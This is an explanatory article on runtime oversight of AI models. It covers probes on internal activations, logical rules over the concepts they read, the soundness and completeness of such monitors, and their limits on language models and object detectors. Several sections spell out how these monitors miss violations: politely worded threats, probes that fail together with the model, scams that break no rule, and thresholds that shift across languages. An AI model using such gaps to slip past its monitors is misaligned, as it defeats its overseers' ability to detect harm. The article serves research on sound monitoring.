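# Logical rule checks on probed internal concepts as runtime oversight of AI models

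## Probes, rules and the monitor built from them

A logical rule check on probed concepts is a method for supervising an AI model while it runs. Small classifiers called probes take readings from inside the model's neural network and estimate whether concepts such as "threat" or "taxation" are present there. The monitor checks the combined estimates against a logical rule and raises an alarm if they break it. Researchers have built such monitors for image classifiers and for language models, the systems behind chatbots.

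One rule in *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) is that a model must not make a threat while the topic is taxation. The rule targets scams in which someone posing as the tax authority frightens a victim into paying. Its two basic statements, "the model is making a threat" and "the topic is taxation", are called atoms, and each atom gets its value from one probe.

### Activations and concept probes

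A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the network computes a list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. In models with seven or eight billion parameters, this list typically has 3,000 to 8,000 entries, according to Rozenfeld and colleagues. Image networks also have activations, computed from pixels instead of words.

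The idea of a probe goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which studied image networks and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a system. Builders fit a probe's parameters separately from the network's, and taking a reading does not change the network.

The simplest kind, a linear probe, fits on one line. Write h for the list of activations, w for an equally long list of weights, and b for a single number, the bias. Then

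score = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The dot product w · h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The logistic sigmoid σ then maps w · h + b to a score between 0 and 1. For example, with three activations h = (2, −1, 0.5), weights w = (1.5, 0.5, −1) and b = −1, the sum is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 1 = 1, and the score is σ(1), about 0.73.

The weights come from labelled examples. To build a threat probe, an engineer collects texts that contain threats and texts that do not, runs them all through the model, and records the activations. An optimiser then adjusts w and b to raise the scores of the threats and lower those of the other texts. The usual penalty is cross-entropy, which for a score of 0.73 is 0.31 if the text was a threat and 1.31 if it was not. The model's own parameters stay fixed.

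The negative examples affect which concept a probe learns to detect. If every threat in the training set mentions the police and no harmless text does, the probe can reach a low penalty by detecting mentions of the police instead of threats. *The Attentional White Bear Effect* (2026) therefore pairs prompts that evoke a concept with prompts close in meaning that leave it out, and evaluates the probe on prompts held back from training. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, had the same problem when they asked a language model to write their training data. Its first attempts relied on a few telltale words, so they changed the procedure and filtered out examples dominated by such words.

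A text of 500 tokens yields 500 lists of activations, but the monitor may need a single score. It can average over tokens, take the maximum, use only the last token, or let the probe learn how much weight to give each token. A ten-word threat in a long conversation barely changes an average, so Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) designed some of the probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* around maxima.

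A probe score such as 0.73 may behave like a probability on text resembling the training examples, but it may not on other text. McKenzie and colleagues judged their probes' scores too poorly calibrated to treat 0.5 as the point of greatest uncertainty, so they used the median score instead.

### Sparse autoencoder features

A concept reading can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to break activations into parts that are easier to interpret. It is needed because single neurons are hard to name. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

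The autoencoder's encoder computes a much longer list of feature values, z = f(W_e h + b_e), from the activations h. A penalty during training keeps most of these values at or near zero, and the decoder is trained to rebuild h from the few that remain. Bricken and colleagues used this method to break the activity of 512 neurons into anywhere from 512 to 131,072 features. Nobody labels the data. After training, someone names each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and describing what they have in common.

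A probe is trained to detect a concept that people have already named, whereas an autoencoder finds patterns in the activations that people must then try to name. Autoencoders are therefore useful for exploring a model but awkward for writing rules because, as Rozenfeld and colleagues object, training may never produce a feature for the concept a rule needs. Some features also have no clear meaning, and *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes the method's efficacy as still under debate.

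Where a suitable feature exists, it is easy to turn into an atom. *GATEWATCH* (Spanioli and David, 2026) counts a feature as firing on a token when its value exceeds a threshold, then records whether it fired on the last token, on any token, or on at least two tokens. Each record is a yes-or-no value that a logical rule can use.

### The connectives

In two-valued logic every statement is either true or false. Connectives build larger statements out of atoms, and the truth of the result depends only on the truth of the parts:

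| A | B | NOT A | A AND B | A OR B | IF A THEN B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | false | true | false |
| false | true | true | false | true | true |
| false | false | true | false | false | true |

The IF-THEN in the last column is false only when A is true and B is false, which makes it equivalent to (NOT A) OR B (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Propositional Logic*, 2023). It is therefore true whenever A is false, so every picture without an arm satisfies the rule "If there is an arm, there is a person."

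The tax-scam rule can be written in several equivalent forms. Two of them forbid the combination: NOT (threat AND taxation), and IF threat THEN NOT taxation. Rozenfeld and colleagues use a third, which describes the bad pattern, threat AND taxation, and treats a match as a violation.

AND is also weaker here than in ordinary speech. "Threat AND taxation" is true whenever both atoms are true, even if the threat has nothing to do with tax. For example, a model that quotes a film villain's threats while explaining a tax form satisfies the condition.

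### The monitor

Runtime verification is the practice of checking a rule against a system as it operates. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines a monitor as a device that "reads a finite trace and yields a certain verdict", where the trace is the record of what the system has done so far. The verdict may be true or false, or a probability between 0 and 1. A monitor checks only the current run, so it does not need a description of everything the system could do, which nobody has for a large neural network.

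Leucker and Schallhart argue for a third verdict, "inconclusive", for rules of the form "this must never happen". Until the forbidden event occurs, the rest of the run could either keep the rule or break it. For example, if a tax-scam monitor has raised no alarm halfway through a conversation, the scam may still occur in the second half.

*Introduction to Runtime Verification*, by Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, separates the name of an event from whatever detects it. For example, "temperatureLimit" is a label in a rule, and a sensor detects when it applies. In ordinary software, the detector is often a line of code that reports a variable, so there is little doubt about whether the event occurred. A monitor built on probes instead uses a trained classifier, which has its own error rate.

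Suppose, then, that a model posing as a tax official writes "You owe $3,000 in back taxes", followed by "Pay by five o'clock or officers will come to arrest you". As the model generates each token, the monitor copies the activations at its chosen layers and feeds them to the two probes. On the first sentence the taxation score peaks at 0.97 and the threat score at 0.12. On the second, taxation falls to 0.31 and threat reaches 0.93. (The numbers are invented.)

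Neither sentence scores high on both concepts, so a monitor that judged each sentence separately would miss the scam. Rozenfeld and colleagues therefore mark a concept as present if it has appeared on any token within a window, which in their experiments usually covers the whole conversation. With a threshold of 0.5 for each probe, both atoms become true and the AND fires at the second sentence. The drawback of a long window is that unrelated passages can satisfy the same rule, such as a threat in a bedtime story and a question about tax returns an hour later.

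The monitor just described applies thresholds to the scores before it applies the logic. It can instead combine the scores first using fuzzy logic, in which a statement can have any truth value from 0 to 1. One fuzzy version of AND takes the lower of the two values, here 0.93. The monitor then compares this violation score with a single threshold to decide whether to raise the alarm.

How to respond to an alarm is a separate decision. The system can stop the model, replace its answer with a prepared text, or alter the activations to push the model away from the behaviour. A milder option is to pass the conversation to a slower checker that uses more compute, as McKenzie and colleagues propose for cases where a probe is uncertain.

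### Counting right and wrong alarms

In an example set of 1,000 conversations, 100 are tax scams and 900 are harmless. The monitor raises an alarm on 80 of the scams and misses 20. It also raises false alarms on 45 harmless conversations and raises no alarm on the other 855.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, or recall | share of real cases that trigger an alarm | 80 / 100 = 0.80 |
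| False positive rate | share of harmless cases that trigger an alarm | 45 / 900 = 0.05 |
| Precision | share of alarms that are right | 80 / 125 = 0.64 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 1.024 / 1.44 ≈ 0.71 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays low if either of them is low.

Precision and F1 depend on how common the real cases are. If the same monitor, with the same true and false positive rates, runs on 100,000 conversations that again include 100 scams, it still catches 80. But it also raises false alarms on 5% of the 99,900 harmless conversations, or 4,995, and precision drops from 64% to about 1.6%. Scams are presumably rare in real traffic, so results from a test set in which a tenth or a half of the conversations are scams are a poor guide to how many alarms will be worth reading.

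All four measures also depend on the threshold, but AUC does not. AUC is the area under the curve that plots true positive rate against false positive rate as the threshold moves. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen real case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, counting ties as half, so guessing gives 0.5. Suppose three scams score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four harmless conversations score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The scam scores higher in 11 of the 12 possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92.

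A monitor can have a high AUC and still be poor, because AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones that no operator would use. McKenzie and colleagues therefore also report the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%.

Any such figure depends on what counted as a real case. If a real case is a token that truly expresses a threat, the figure tests one probe. If it is a conversation that contains both a threat and taxation, the figure tests how well the monitor detects a broken rule. If it is an actual scam, the figure also tests the choice of rule. The same monitor can score very differently on these three tests.

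### Why anyone builds monitors this way

An alternative is to train one classifier directly on examples of the bad behaviour. Rozenfeld and colleagues argue that such classifiers also learn whatever else the examples have in common, so a detector trained on hate speech also flags harmless discussion of ethnic cultures. It is often hard to tell why a classifier flagged something, and changing the policy means collecting data and training again. Their own approach follows computer security, where defenders have long shared written detection rules that anyone can inspect and adapt.

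A person who knows no machine learning can read a rule over concepts, and each alarm comes with the concepts that triggered it and the tokens where they appeared. Rules are also easy to edit. If the tax-scam rule keeps firing on crime novels, an operator can change it to "threat AND taxation AND NOT fiction" without changing the model. This works only if a fiction probe already exists, because a probe for a new concept has to be trained on labelled examples of that concept.

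Kramár and colleagues point out that having a second language model of similar size check every conversation could double computing costs. Probes add far less computation because they reuse activations that the model has already computed. A model with seven billion parameters performs very roughly seven billion multiplications per token, whereas a linear probe on 4,096 activations adds 4,096. A hundred such probes would add less than 0.01%, and checking the logical rules adds almost nothing. Sparse autoencoders require more computation, but Spanioli and David avoid most of it by computing only the features that their rules use.

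The rules are only partly readable. "Threat AND taxation" is plain English, but the threat probe is a list of several thousand weights, and Spanioli and David note that the individual activations those weights multiply rarely correspond to recognisable concepts. An overseer can check a rule's logic by reading it, but only testing can establish whether the threat probe tracks threats.

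## What a trustworthy violation signal would have to be

If the tax-scam monitor raises an alarm, then at a minimum the formula "threat AND taxation" came out true on the probe scores. The operator would also like to conclude that the model really made a threat in a conversation about taxation and so broke the rule. Ultimately, the operator wants to know whether a scam was under way.

These three claims need different evidence. Anyone with the logged scores can redo the calculation and confirm that the formula came out true. An explicit rule check has an advantage here over a trained detector that receives its rule as text, because such a detector can give the same verdict even after someone changes or deletes the rule, a failure called rule blindness. Someone has to read the conversation to find out whether the model broke the rule. Whether a scam was under way may depend on facts outside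 the conversation, such as who asked for the text, since a company might request exactly this message to train its staff to recognise scams.

It is easy to slide from one claim to the next, especially when the log entry reads "violation: 0.93".

### Sound alarms and complete monitors

Runtime verification has exact terms for the link between an alarm and a broken rule. Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2019), in *An Operational Guide to Monitorability*, treat a rule as the set P of all runs that keep it. A monitor can accept a run, reject it or give no verdict, and rejecting corresponds to raising an alarm. The monitor is sound for P if, for every run f,

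- if the monitor rejects f, then f is not in P, and
- if the monitor accepts f, then f is in P.

It is violation-complete if, for every run f,

- if f is not in P, then the monitor rejects f.

A monitor is sound if it never raises a false alarm, and complete if it never misses a run that breaks the rule. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (2026) extends these standard definitions to rules about timing and proves that a sound monitor can never reach both "yes" and "no" on the same run.

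Completeness here requires a monitor to catch every violation, but not to confirm every run that keeps the rule. Aceto and colleagues prove that no sound monitor can do both unless every run keeps the rule or every run breaks it. A run may end at any point, even before its first event, so a monitor that did both would need a verdict on the empty run. Verdicts are final and every run extends the empty one, so that verdict would apply to every possible run.

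Soundness and completeness are each of little use alone, because a monitor can be sound by never raising an alarm or complete by always raising one. Aceto and colleagues call soundness "not negotiable" but note that a monitor that is only sound may never give a verdict.

In program analysis, "sound" often means the opposite of what it means in runtime verification. A sound static analyser misses no fault of the kind it looks for, but it may raise many false alarms. In runtime verification, the word for such an analyser is "complete". A promise of "sound monitoring" could therefore mean either no false alarms or no misses.

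### What classical runtime verification guarantees

For ordinary software, a monitor can often be both sound and complete. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, defines a verdict by what an observer can know. The monitor outputs "false" only if every run that fits the observations so far breaks the rule, and "true" only if every such run keeps it. Otherwise the verdict is inconclusive. No later observation can change a "true" or "false" verdict.

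The tax-scam rule is an easy case because "a threat and taxation never occur in the same conversation" is a safety property. Any run that breaks it does so at a definite point, and nothing later can repair the violation. If the monitor reads both atoms correctly at every token, it can raise its alarm exactly when the rule is broken.

The whole guarantee depends on that "if". Bollig lists complete observation of every atomic statement among the standard assumptions of classical runtime verification. *Uncertainty in runtime verification* (Taleb, Hallé and Khoury, 2023), a survey of the field, likewise found that most approaches assume complete and error-free access to the record of events. *If At First You Don't Succeed* (2023) calls the condition veracity, meaning that the traces the monitor collects must really come from the system. It then defines soundness and completeness for monitors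 that already meet this condition.

Probe readings are only estimates, so a monitor built on them fails this condition. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) warn engineers of vehicles and robots against treating uncertain neural predictions as "unquestionable symbolic facts". They want a component to report "unknown" when its uncertainty is too high. A probe with a single threshold of 0.5 instead reports "true" for scores of both 0.51 and 0.99, so the rule check cannot tell them apart.

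All that remains of the classical guarantee is that the verdict is right if the atoms have the right values. A proof that the rule check is correct therefore shows only that the formula came out true on the scores. It takes separate evidence to show that the verdict agrees with a check on the true states of the world, a property that *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calls semantic correctness.

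### When the readings are noisy

Engineers already deal with unreliable readings. Messages from the Mars Science Laboratory sometimes arrive out of order, and drones lose telemetry. *What Can We Monitor Over Unreliable Channels?* (Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister) models such faults as changes to the recorded trace and introduces the trustworthy verdict, one guaranteed to be correct despite the change. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) builds a logic for comparing results of this kind. It covers readings that go missing, repeat, swap places or are replaced by wrong ones (corruption). Corruption best describes probe errors, because a probe scores every token in the right order but some scores are wrong.

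Under the rule "no threats", a single threat reading proves a violation only if every reading is known to be correct. If even one reading may be corrupt, the threat reading could be that one.

Kauffman and colleagues showed that a verdict that is trustworthy under one change is trustworthy under any number of them. But enough corrupted readings can turn any finite record into any other of the same length. Ferguson and colleagues accordingly prove that if a rule's verdicts all survive corruption, the rule gets the same verdict on every run, which makes a monitor for it useless.

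The way out is to put a limit on the errors and demand a margin of evidence. Let at most l readings be corrupt. Ferguson and colleagues prove that

- if the readings show B at k + l steps or more, B really occurred at k steps or more, and
- if the readings never show B, B may still have occurred at up to l steps.

They also prove that k + l is the lowest count that gives this guarantee. Under *GATEWATCH*'s two-token option, for example, two firings guarantee one real occurrence if at most one reading is wrong.

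The margin makes the monitor less complete. With l = 5, a monitor that must never raise a false alarm has to wait for six threat readings. Errors may hide five of the true readings, so the monitor is certain to reach six only if the concept is present on at least eleven tokens (2l + 1 in general). An operator can lower the count to catch shorter threats, but then a harmless text with enough corrupt readings will trigger an alarm, a trade-off that does not arise with perfect readings.

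A bigger difficulty is that a probe does not come with a limit l on its errors. With a false positive rate of 1% per token, a threat probe would produce an average of five false readings in a harmless text of 500 tokens. If the errors were independent, a little over 1% of such texts would contain more than ten false readings. But the errors are probably not independent, since whatever causes a false reading on one token is likely to be present on the next. The theorems show what follows from a known bound on errors, but that bound still has to be established for probes.

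Counting more readings does not always help, either. Bollig describes two small systems in which an invisible error may occur. In one, a visible signal follows the error, so an observer can eventually infer what happened. In the other, nothing visible ever changes, so no monitor can ever detect the error. A tax-scam monitor would have the same problem if its threat probe did not respond to politely worded threats. If the readings are identical with and without such a threat, no rule over those readings can tell the two conversations apart.

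Other work on uncertain observations weakens the guarantee in different ways. Bartocci and Grosu (2013), in *Monitoring with uncertainty*, used statistical models of a program to fill the gaps left when its monitor is switched off to save time. Taleb and colleagues found that some methods consider every way of filling a gap and report all the possible verdicts, while others report a probability that the rule holds. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) proves conditions under which a verdict reached with limited visibility also holds for a monitor with perfect information. According to *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring Under Uncertainties and Assumptions*, declaring assumptions about the run can make verdicts from imprecise inputs more precise.

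The monitor in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) is probably the most similar to a probe-based monitor. It has access only to a representation that a neural network computes from camera images, not to the true state of the system. It aims to give a lower bound on how well the system satisfies a rule, valid with probability at least 1 − α for a chosen α. This is a more realistic target for probes than strict soundness. Instead of requiring no false alarms, an operator could require false alarms in at most 1% of harmless conversations, but this is useful only if the 1% limit holds for the conversations the monitor will be used on.

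### The case for trust in four premises

With error rates in place of certainty, the argument for trusting one of these monitors goes as follows:

1. Each probe tracks its concept. Its score is high when the concept is present and low when it is absent.
2. The connectives carry the truth of the atoms to the rule. If the atoms have the right values, so does the formula.
3. The threshold gives known error rates in use, and not only on the test set.
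4. A broken rule marks what the overseer cares about, and the rules cover it.

Therefore an alarm is good evidence that something the overseer cares about is happening, and silence is good evidence that it is not.

All four premises are needed. Suppose, to test the first, that a threat probe actually responds to mentions of the police. Suppose also that in conversations about tax, harmless messages mention the police as often as threats do, because people write about reporting scams. The probe then fires on the same share of threats and harmless messages at every threshold, so an alarm is no evidence of a threat, even if the operator knows both rates exactly.

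A monitor can fail even with good probes if its logic loses their information. Suppose every probe scores 0.65 when its concept is present and 0.35 when it is absent, which separates the two cases perfectly. A rule forbids three concepts from occurring together, and the monitor combines their scores with the Łukasiewicz AND, a fuzzy version that adds two values and subtracts 1, with a floor of 0. If all three concepts are present, the first two give 0.65 + 0.65 − 1 = 0.30, and adding the third gives 0.30 + 0.65 − 1 = −0.05, which becomes 0. The violation score is also 0 when none of the concepts is present, so no threshold can separate the two cases. The matching OR, which adds values up to a ceiling of 1, has the opposite problem: three absent concepts at 0.35 each already give the full score of 1.

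The third premise can fail while the scores remain informative. Suppose an operator tests a monitor on English conversations, finds that harmless ones score below 0.4 and scams above 0.8, and sets the alarm threshold at 0.5. In Portuguese, all the scores run higher, with harmless conversations between 0.6 and 0.7 and scams above 0.9. The monitor still ranks every scam above every harmless conversation, but it raises an alarm on all the Portuguese conversations because they all score above 0.5.

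As for the fourth premise, the staff-training message breaks the rule but harms nobody. Conversely, a scammer can offer a tax refund and ask for the victim's card details. That message contains no threat, so even a perfect monitor for this rule does not flag it, and the victim loses money. Zheng and colleagues argue more generally that even formally verified properties of a model give practical assurance only when engineers connect them to the requirements of the surrounding system.

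Sound alarms and completeness each need about half of this:

| Premise | What sound alarms need | What completeness needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Probes | Scores stay low when the concept is absent | Scores are high whenever the concept is present |
| 2. Connectives | The violation score is high only if the atoms break the rule | The violation score is high whenever the atoms break the rule |
| 3. Threshold | A known false-alarm rate in use | A known miss rate in use |
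| 4. Choice of rules | Nothing, unless an alarm is to mean harm; then every broken rule must involve harm | Nothing, unless silence is to mean no harm; then every harm must break some rule |

Under the strict definitions, a monitor can be sound and complete for a rule that is not worth enforcing. Premise 4 matters only for inferring harm from a broken rule, but an overseer will nearly always want to make that inference.

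The first row of the table assumes a rule without NOT, because negation swaps the effects of a probe's false positives and false negatives. In "threat AND taxation AND NOT fiction", a fiction probe that misses a crime novel causes a false alarm, while one that classifies a real scam as fiction causes the rule to miss a violation. An operator who adds the exception to get rid of false alarms therefore makes completeness depend on the fiction probe's false positives as well.

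## Rules that check a vision model's output against its internal concepts

Object detectors are vision networks that draw a box around each person, car or other object they find in a picture. In a driverless car, the worst mistake is missing a pedestrian. The detector's confidence scores are little help in catching this mistake. *TRIM* (2026), a paper on monitoring 3D detectors, points out that a missed object may have no candidate box at all, and so no score.

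Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, built the first system of this kind, which used probes and a logical rule to look for people the detector had missed. Their main rule is that a body part belongs to a person. A detector trained to find people has probably learned something about arms and eyes, even though "person" is the only label it outputs. If an arm probe fires where the detector has drawn no person box, the network's output is inconsistent with its internal concepts.

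A rule that requires a vision model's output to agree with its internal concepts is a consistency check. Other consistency checks use only outputs. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes one that flags objects which keep appearing and disappearing between video frames, and another that turns the highway code into logical assertions. Probes also allow rules about concepts that the model doesn't output. Schwalbe's doctoral thesis on automated driving, *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance* (2022), notes that many safety requirements, such as "eyes usually belong to an obstacle", concern everyday concepts, while a detector's output covers only a few classes.

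### From probe scores to an alarm

Schwalbe and colleagues used two detectors, Mask R-CNN and the smaller EfficientDet D1, both already trained on the public MS COCO photo dataset. They attached five probes to each detector, one each for eye, arm, wrist, leg and ankle. A layer of an image network holds a grid of positions with a list of activations at each one, and the probe applies the same linear formula and sigmoid at every position. This gives a mask, a map of scores between 0 and 1, which they enlarged to the size of the picture. They made the true masks for training from the joints marked in MS COCO, drawing discs around eyes, wrists and ankles and thick lines along the limbs.

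The value for "person" comes from the detector's output. Every pixel inside a predicted person box gets the confidence of that box, and pixels outside all boxes get 0. For each pixel p, the rule is then

F(p) = IF (eye(p) OR arm(p) OR wrist(p) OR leg(p) OR ankle(p)) THEN person(p).

A more lenient version of the rule requires only a nearby person pixel, but it needed a lot of memory, so the main experiments require a person at the same pixel.

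The violation score of a pixel is M(p) = 1 − F(p). Let b be the combined body-part value and q the person value. With IF-THEN read as (NOT body part) OR person, and the product version of fuzzy logic, this simplifies to

M(p) = b × (1 − q).

Suppose the arm probe gives 0.7, the wrist probe 0.4 and the others 0. The product OR gives b = 0.7 + 0.4 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.82. If there is no person box at this pixel, M is 0.82. If there is a box with confidence 0.9, M falls to 0.082. (The authors also tried other fuzzy logics and ordinary two-valued logic, with small differences in most results.)

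Single pixels often score high by accident. For example, enlarging a coarse mask can make body parts spill over the edge of a person's box, which violates the rule all along that edge. The monitor therefore averages M over every window of 33 × 33 pixels, about the height of a head in the test pictures, and takes the highest average as the image's violation score. One stray pixel with M = 1 adds less than 0.001 to its window's average, whereas a 20 × 20 patch at 0.8 raises the average to about 0.29. The monitor raises an alarm when the image's score reaches a threshold.

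Alarms are graded by whether the image is faulty, meaning that at least half the pixels in some 33 × 33 window are missed. A pixel is missed if it lies inside a true person box but has a person value of at most 0.5. An image can be faulty even if the detector found everyone in it, because a predicted box that is 17 pixels too narrow leaves out a strip covering 561 of a window's 1,089 pixels. The share of faulty images also depends heavily on the window size. Of the 2,693 test images, 95% have at least one missed pixel, 49% are faulty with a 17-pixel window, and 27.7% are faulty with the 33-pixel window.

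### How well the probes found body parts

The authors measured each probe by its overlap with the true regions: the area that the predicted and true masks share, divided by the area that either of them covers. Two regions of equal size that share half their area have an overlap of one third. With a threshold of 0.5, the probes scored as follows:

| Concept | Mask R-CNN | EfficientDet D1 |
|---|---|---|
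| Eye | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Leg | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Arm | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Ankle | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Wrist | 0.12 | 0.07 |

The best threshold for each probe raises these figures to between 0.14 and 0.44. For comparison, the detectors' own person masks reach 0.81 and 0.68.

These low overlaps are less of a problem than they appear, because the true masks are themselves approximate, a wrist is tiny compared with the grid of activations, and a probe that fires slightly to one side of an arm can still reveal a missed person. However, the overlap for each concept was computed only on pictures that contain it, so the figures do not measure how often probes fire on pictures with no people, which can cause false alarms. In the pictures with the worst consistency scores, Mask R-CNN seemed to confuse features of people with those of animals and puppets.

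### Comparison with a monitor that always alarms

The violation score separates missed pixels from other pixels fairly well, with an AUC between 0.83 and 0.85 across both detectors and all versions of the logic. For whole images, the AUC is only 0.62 to 0.63 for Mask R-CNN and 0.67 to 0.70 for EfficientDet. The pixel comparison is probably easier because most pixels are background where no body-part probe fires. But an image's score depends on its single worst window, so one probe mistake anywhere in the image can trigger an alarm.

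Schwalbe and colleagues nonetheless conclude that one rule uncovers "a substantial amount of detector errors". Their evidence includes high F-scores for whole images. With precision P and recall R, the general F-score is

F_β = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R).

F1 weights precision and recall equally, F10 mostly measures recall, and F0.1 mostly measures precision. The paper reports the best value of each over all thresholds.

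A useful baseline is a monitor that raises an alarm on every image. Its recall is 1, and its precision equals the share of faulty images, r. At r = 0.277, its F1 is 2r / (1 + r) = 0.554 / 1.277 ≈ 0.43, and its F10 is 101r / (100r + 1) = 27.98 / 28.70 ≈ 0.975. The paper's best F1 and F10 for Mask R-CNN are 0.466 and 0.975. The high F10 is therefore no evidence that the rule works, and the F1 is about 0.03 above the baseline.

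The paper does not state which detector the 27.7% belongs to, but the exact match in F10 suggests Mask R-CNN. It gives no separate figure for EfficientDet, but the share of faulty images, r, can be estimated from the F10 of 0.993. A monitor with its threshold set to 0 alarms on every image and has an F10 of 101r / (100r + 1), so its best F10 cannot be lower than this. Setting the expression equal to 0.993 gives a maximum r of about 0.58, or 0.57 to 0.60 allowing for rounding. The true share is probably close to this maximum, because all six versions of the monitor have the same best F10, as they would if the best setting were to alarm on every image.

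| Score | Mask R-CNN, always alarm | Mask R-CNN, best reported | EfficientDet, always alarm (r = 0.58) | EfficientDet, best reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.43 | 0.466 | 0.74 | 0.755 |
| F10 | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| F0.1 | 0.28 | 0.492 | 0.59 | 0.899 |

The authors also describe recall of at least 0.98 with precision of at least 0.60 as an acceptable balance for EfficientDet. On this estimate, a monitor that always raised an alarm would score nearly the same, with recall of 1 and precision of 0.58.

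The F0.1 row is more favourable. On EfficientDet, the monitor can reach a precision of at least 0.95 while catching at least a tenth of the faulty images. Out of 1,000 images with 580 faulty ones, that is 58 correct alarms and about three false ones, whereas random alarms would be wrong 42% of the time. The highest-scoring alarms are worth a look, even though the monitor provides little information about the remaining 90% of faulty images. The rule helps least with Mask R-CNN, the better detector, where an F0.1 of at most 0.492 means that precision cannot exceed about 0.51 once the monitor catches a tenth of the faulty images.

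The authors compared their monitor only with other versions of itself. According to *TRIM*, other monitors for missed objects learn directly from a detector's activations, without named concepts. It is not known whether the body-part rule catches more than such a monitor would on the same pictures.

The scores are useful before deployment. The images with the worst scores showed that EfficientDet misses people whose faces are only slightly hidden, and that Mask R-CNN draws boxes that are too small when something in front of a person splits the body into separate parts. Engineers can respond to either finding by adding training images of such cases. The average consistency over all pixels is above 0.97 for both detectors, but this number is harder to interpret because the rule is automatically true wherever there is no body part, which is most of a photograph.

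### When the probes and the output fail together

A consistency rule needs no labels at run time because the monitor only compares two readings from the same network. It can therefore run on every new picture, whereas counting a detector's misses normally requires knowing where the people are. The pixel scores show where the two readings disagree, so a car could ignore a warning about a part of the scene far from its path.

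The check can miss errors because both readings come from the same network and can be wrong together. If the early layers fail to detect a pedestrian in deep shadow, the body-part scores stay low and no person box appears. The rule then counts as satisfied, and the violation score is close to 0.

This makes a probe's average performance a poor guide to how many misses the monitor will catch. Suppose the probes find a body part in 70% of all pictures of people. If their failures were unrelated to the detector's, the monitor could catch about 70% of missed people. But if the probes find a body part in only 20% of the pictures where the detector fails, the monitor can catch 20% at most. Its catch rate therefore depends on the probes' recall on the detector's mistakes, which Schwalbe and colleagues do not report separately.

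In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) give some idea of how often the two fail together. They studied ResNet18, an image classifier, on ten classes such as truck, ship and frog. Instead of training a probe for each concept, they learned a linear map from ResNet18's activations to those of CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures. This let them compare the activations with phrases such as "metallic" or "ears". Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) had used the same technique in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* to check logical statements about a vision model offline.

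ResNet18 misclassified 163 of 5,000 test images, and CLIP classified 145 of those correctly. For each of the 145, Hu and colleagues had CLIP classify the image again, using ResNet18's translated activations instead of the image itself. CLIP was still right in 84 cases, so the activations were probably sound and the mistake arose in the final layer. A consistency rule might catch such errors. In the other 61 cases, or 42%, the activations already pointed to the wrong class, so any concepts read from them are likely to be wrong too. When the researchers altered the images slightly to fool ResNet18, this share rose to 93%.

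The 42% may be too low. To test their method, the authors deliberately damaged one block of layers inside the part that computes the activations. The method still attributed 3,064 of the resulting 4,247 errors to the final layer.

An alarm also doesn't show whether the model's output or the probe is wrong. *Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth and Schwalbe, 2025), a position paper without experiments, discusses the rule "if a sign is red and octagonal, it is a stop sign". The rule is violated if the network fails to recognise a stop sign, but also if the probe detects red on a grey sign. *Factor Graph-based Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025), which uses rules over concept outputs to detect manipulated inputs, reports that even unmanipulated inputs rarely satisfy all the rules, so its method tolerates violations of rules with low weight.

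Schwalbe and colleagues list similar limits. They do not guarantee that an inconsistency corresponds to an error, and a probe may be poor because its training examples were biased or because the network never represented the concept well. They add that rules about anatomy carry human assumptions and could lead to unfair safety guarantees. For instance, a rule based on eyes, arms and legs protects a pedestrian less if their limbs are missing or covered.

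### Newer tests

The original evidence comes from two detectors and one dataset. *Runtime Verification of Computer Vision Deep Neural Networks against Symbolic Constraints*, a thesis topic from the University of Lübeck group where Schwalbe now works, says the approach has "only been showcased on a very small setup". Students are asked to find out how many failures break a known rule and how many false alarms there are for each real error.

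Hu and colleagues applied a related test at run time. Their monitor compares an image's pattern of concept readings with the typical patterns of correct and incorrect classifications, rather than using a fixed rule. Overall, it caught 16.3% of misclassified images and left 95.1% of correct ones alone. Only about 41 of the roughly 1,250 test images were misclassified, so these rates imply about seven correct alarms and 59 false ones. The overall catch rate is also hard to reconcile with the paper's figures for the ten individual classes, which range from 50% to 100% and so cannot average 16.3%. Each class figure is based on only about four misclassified images.

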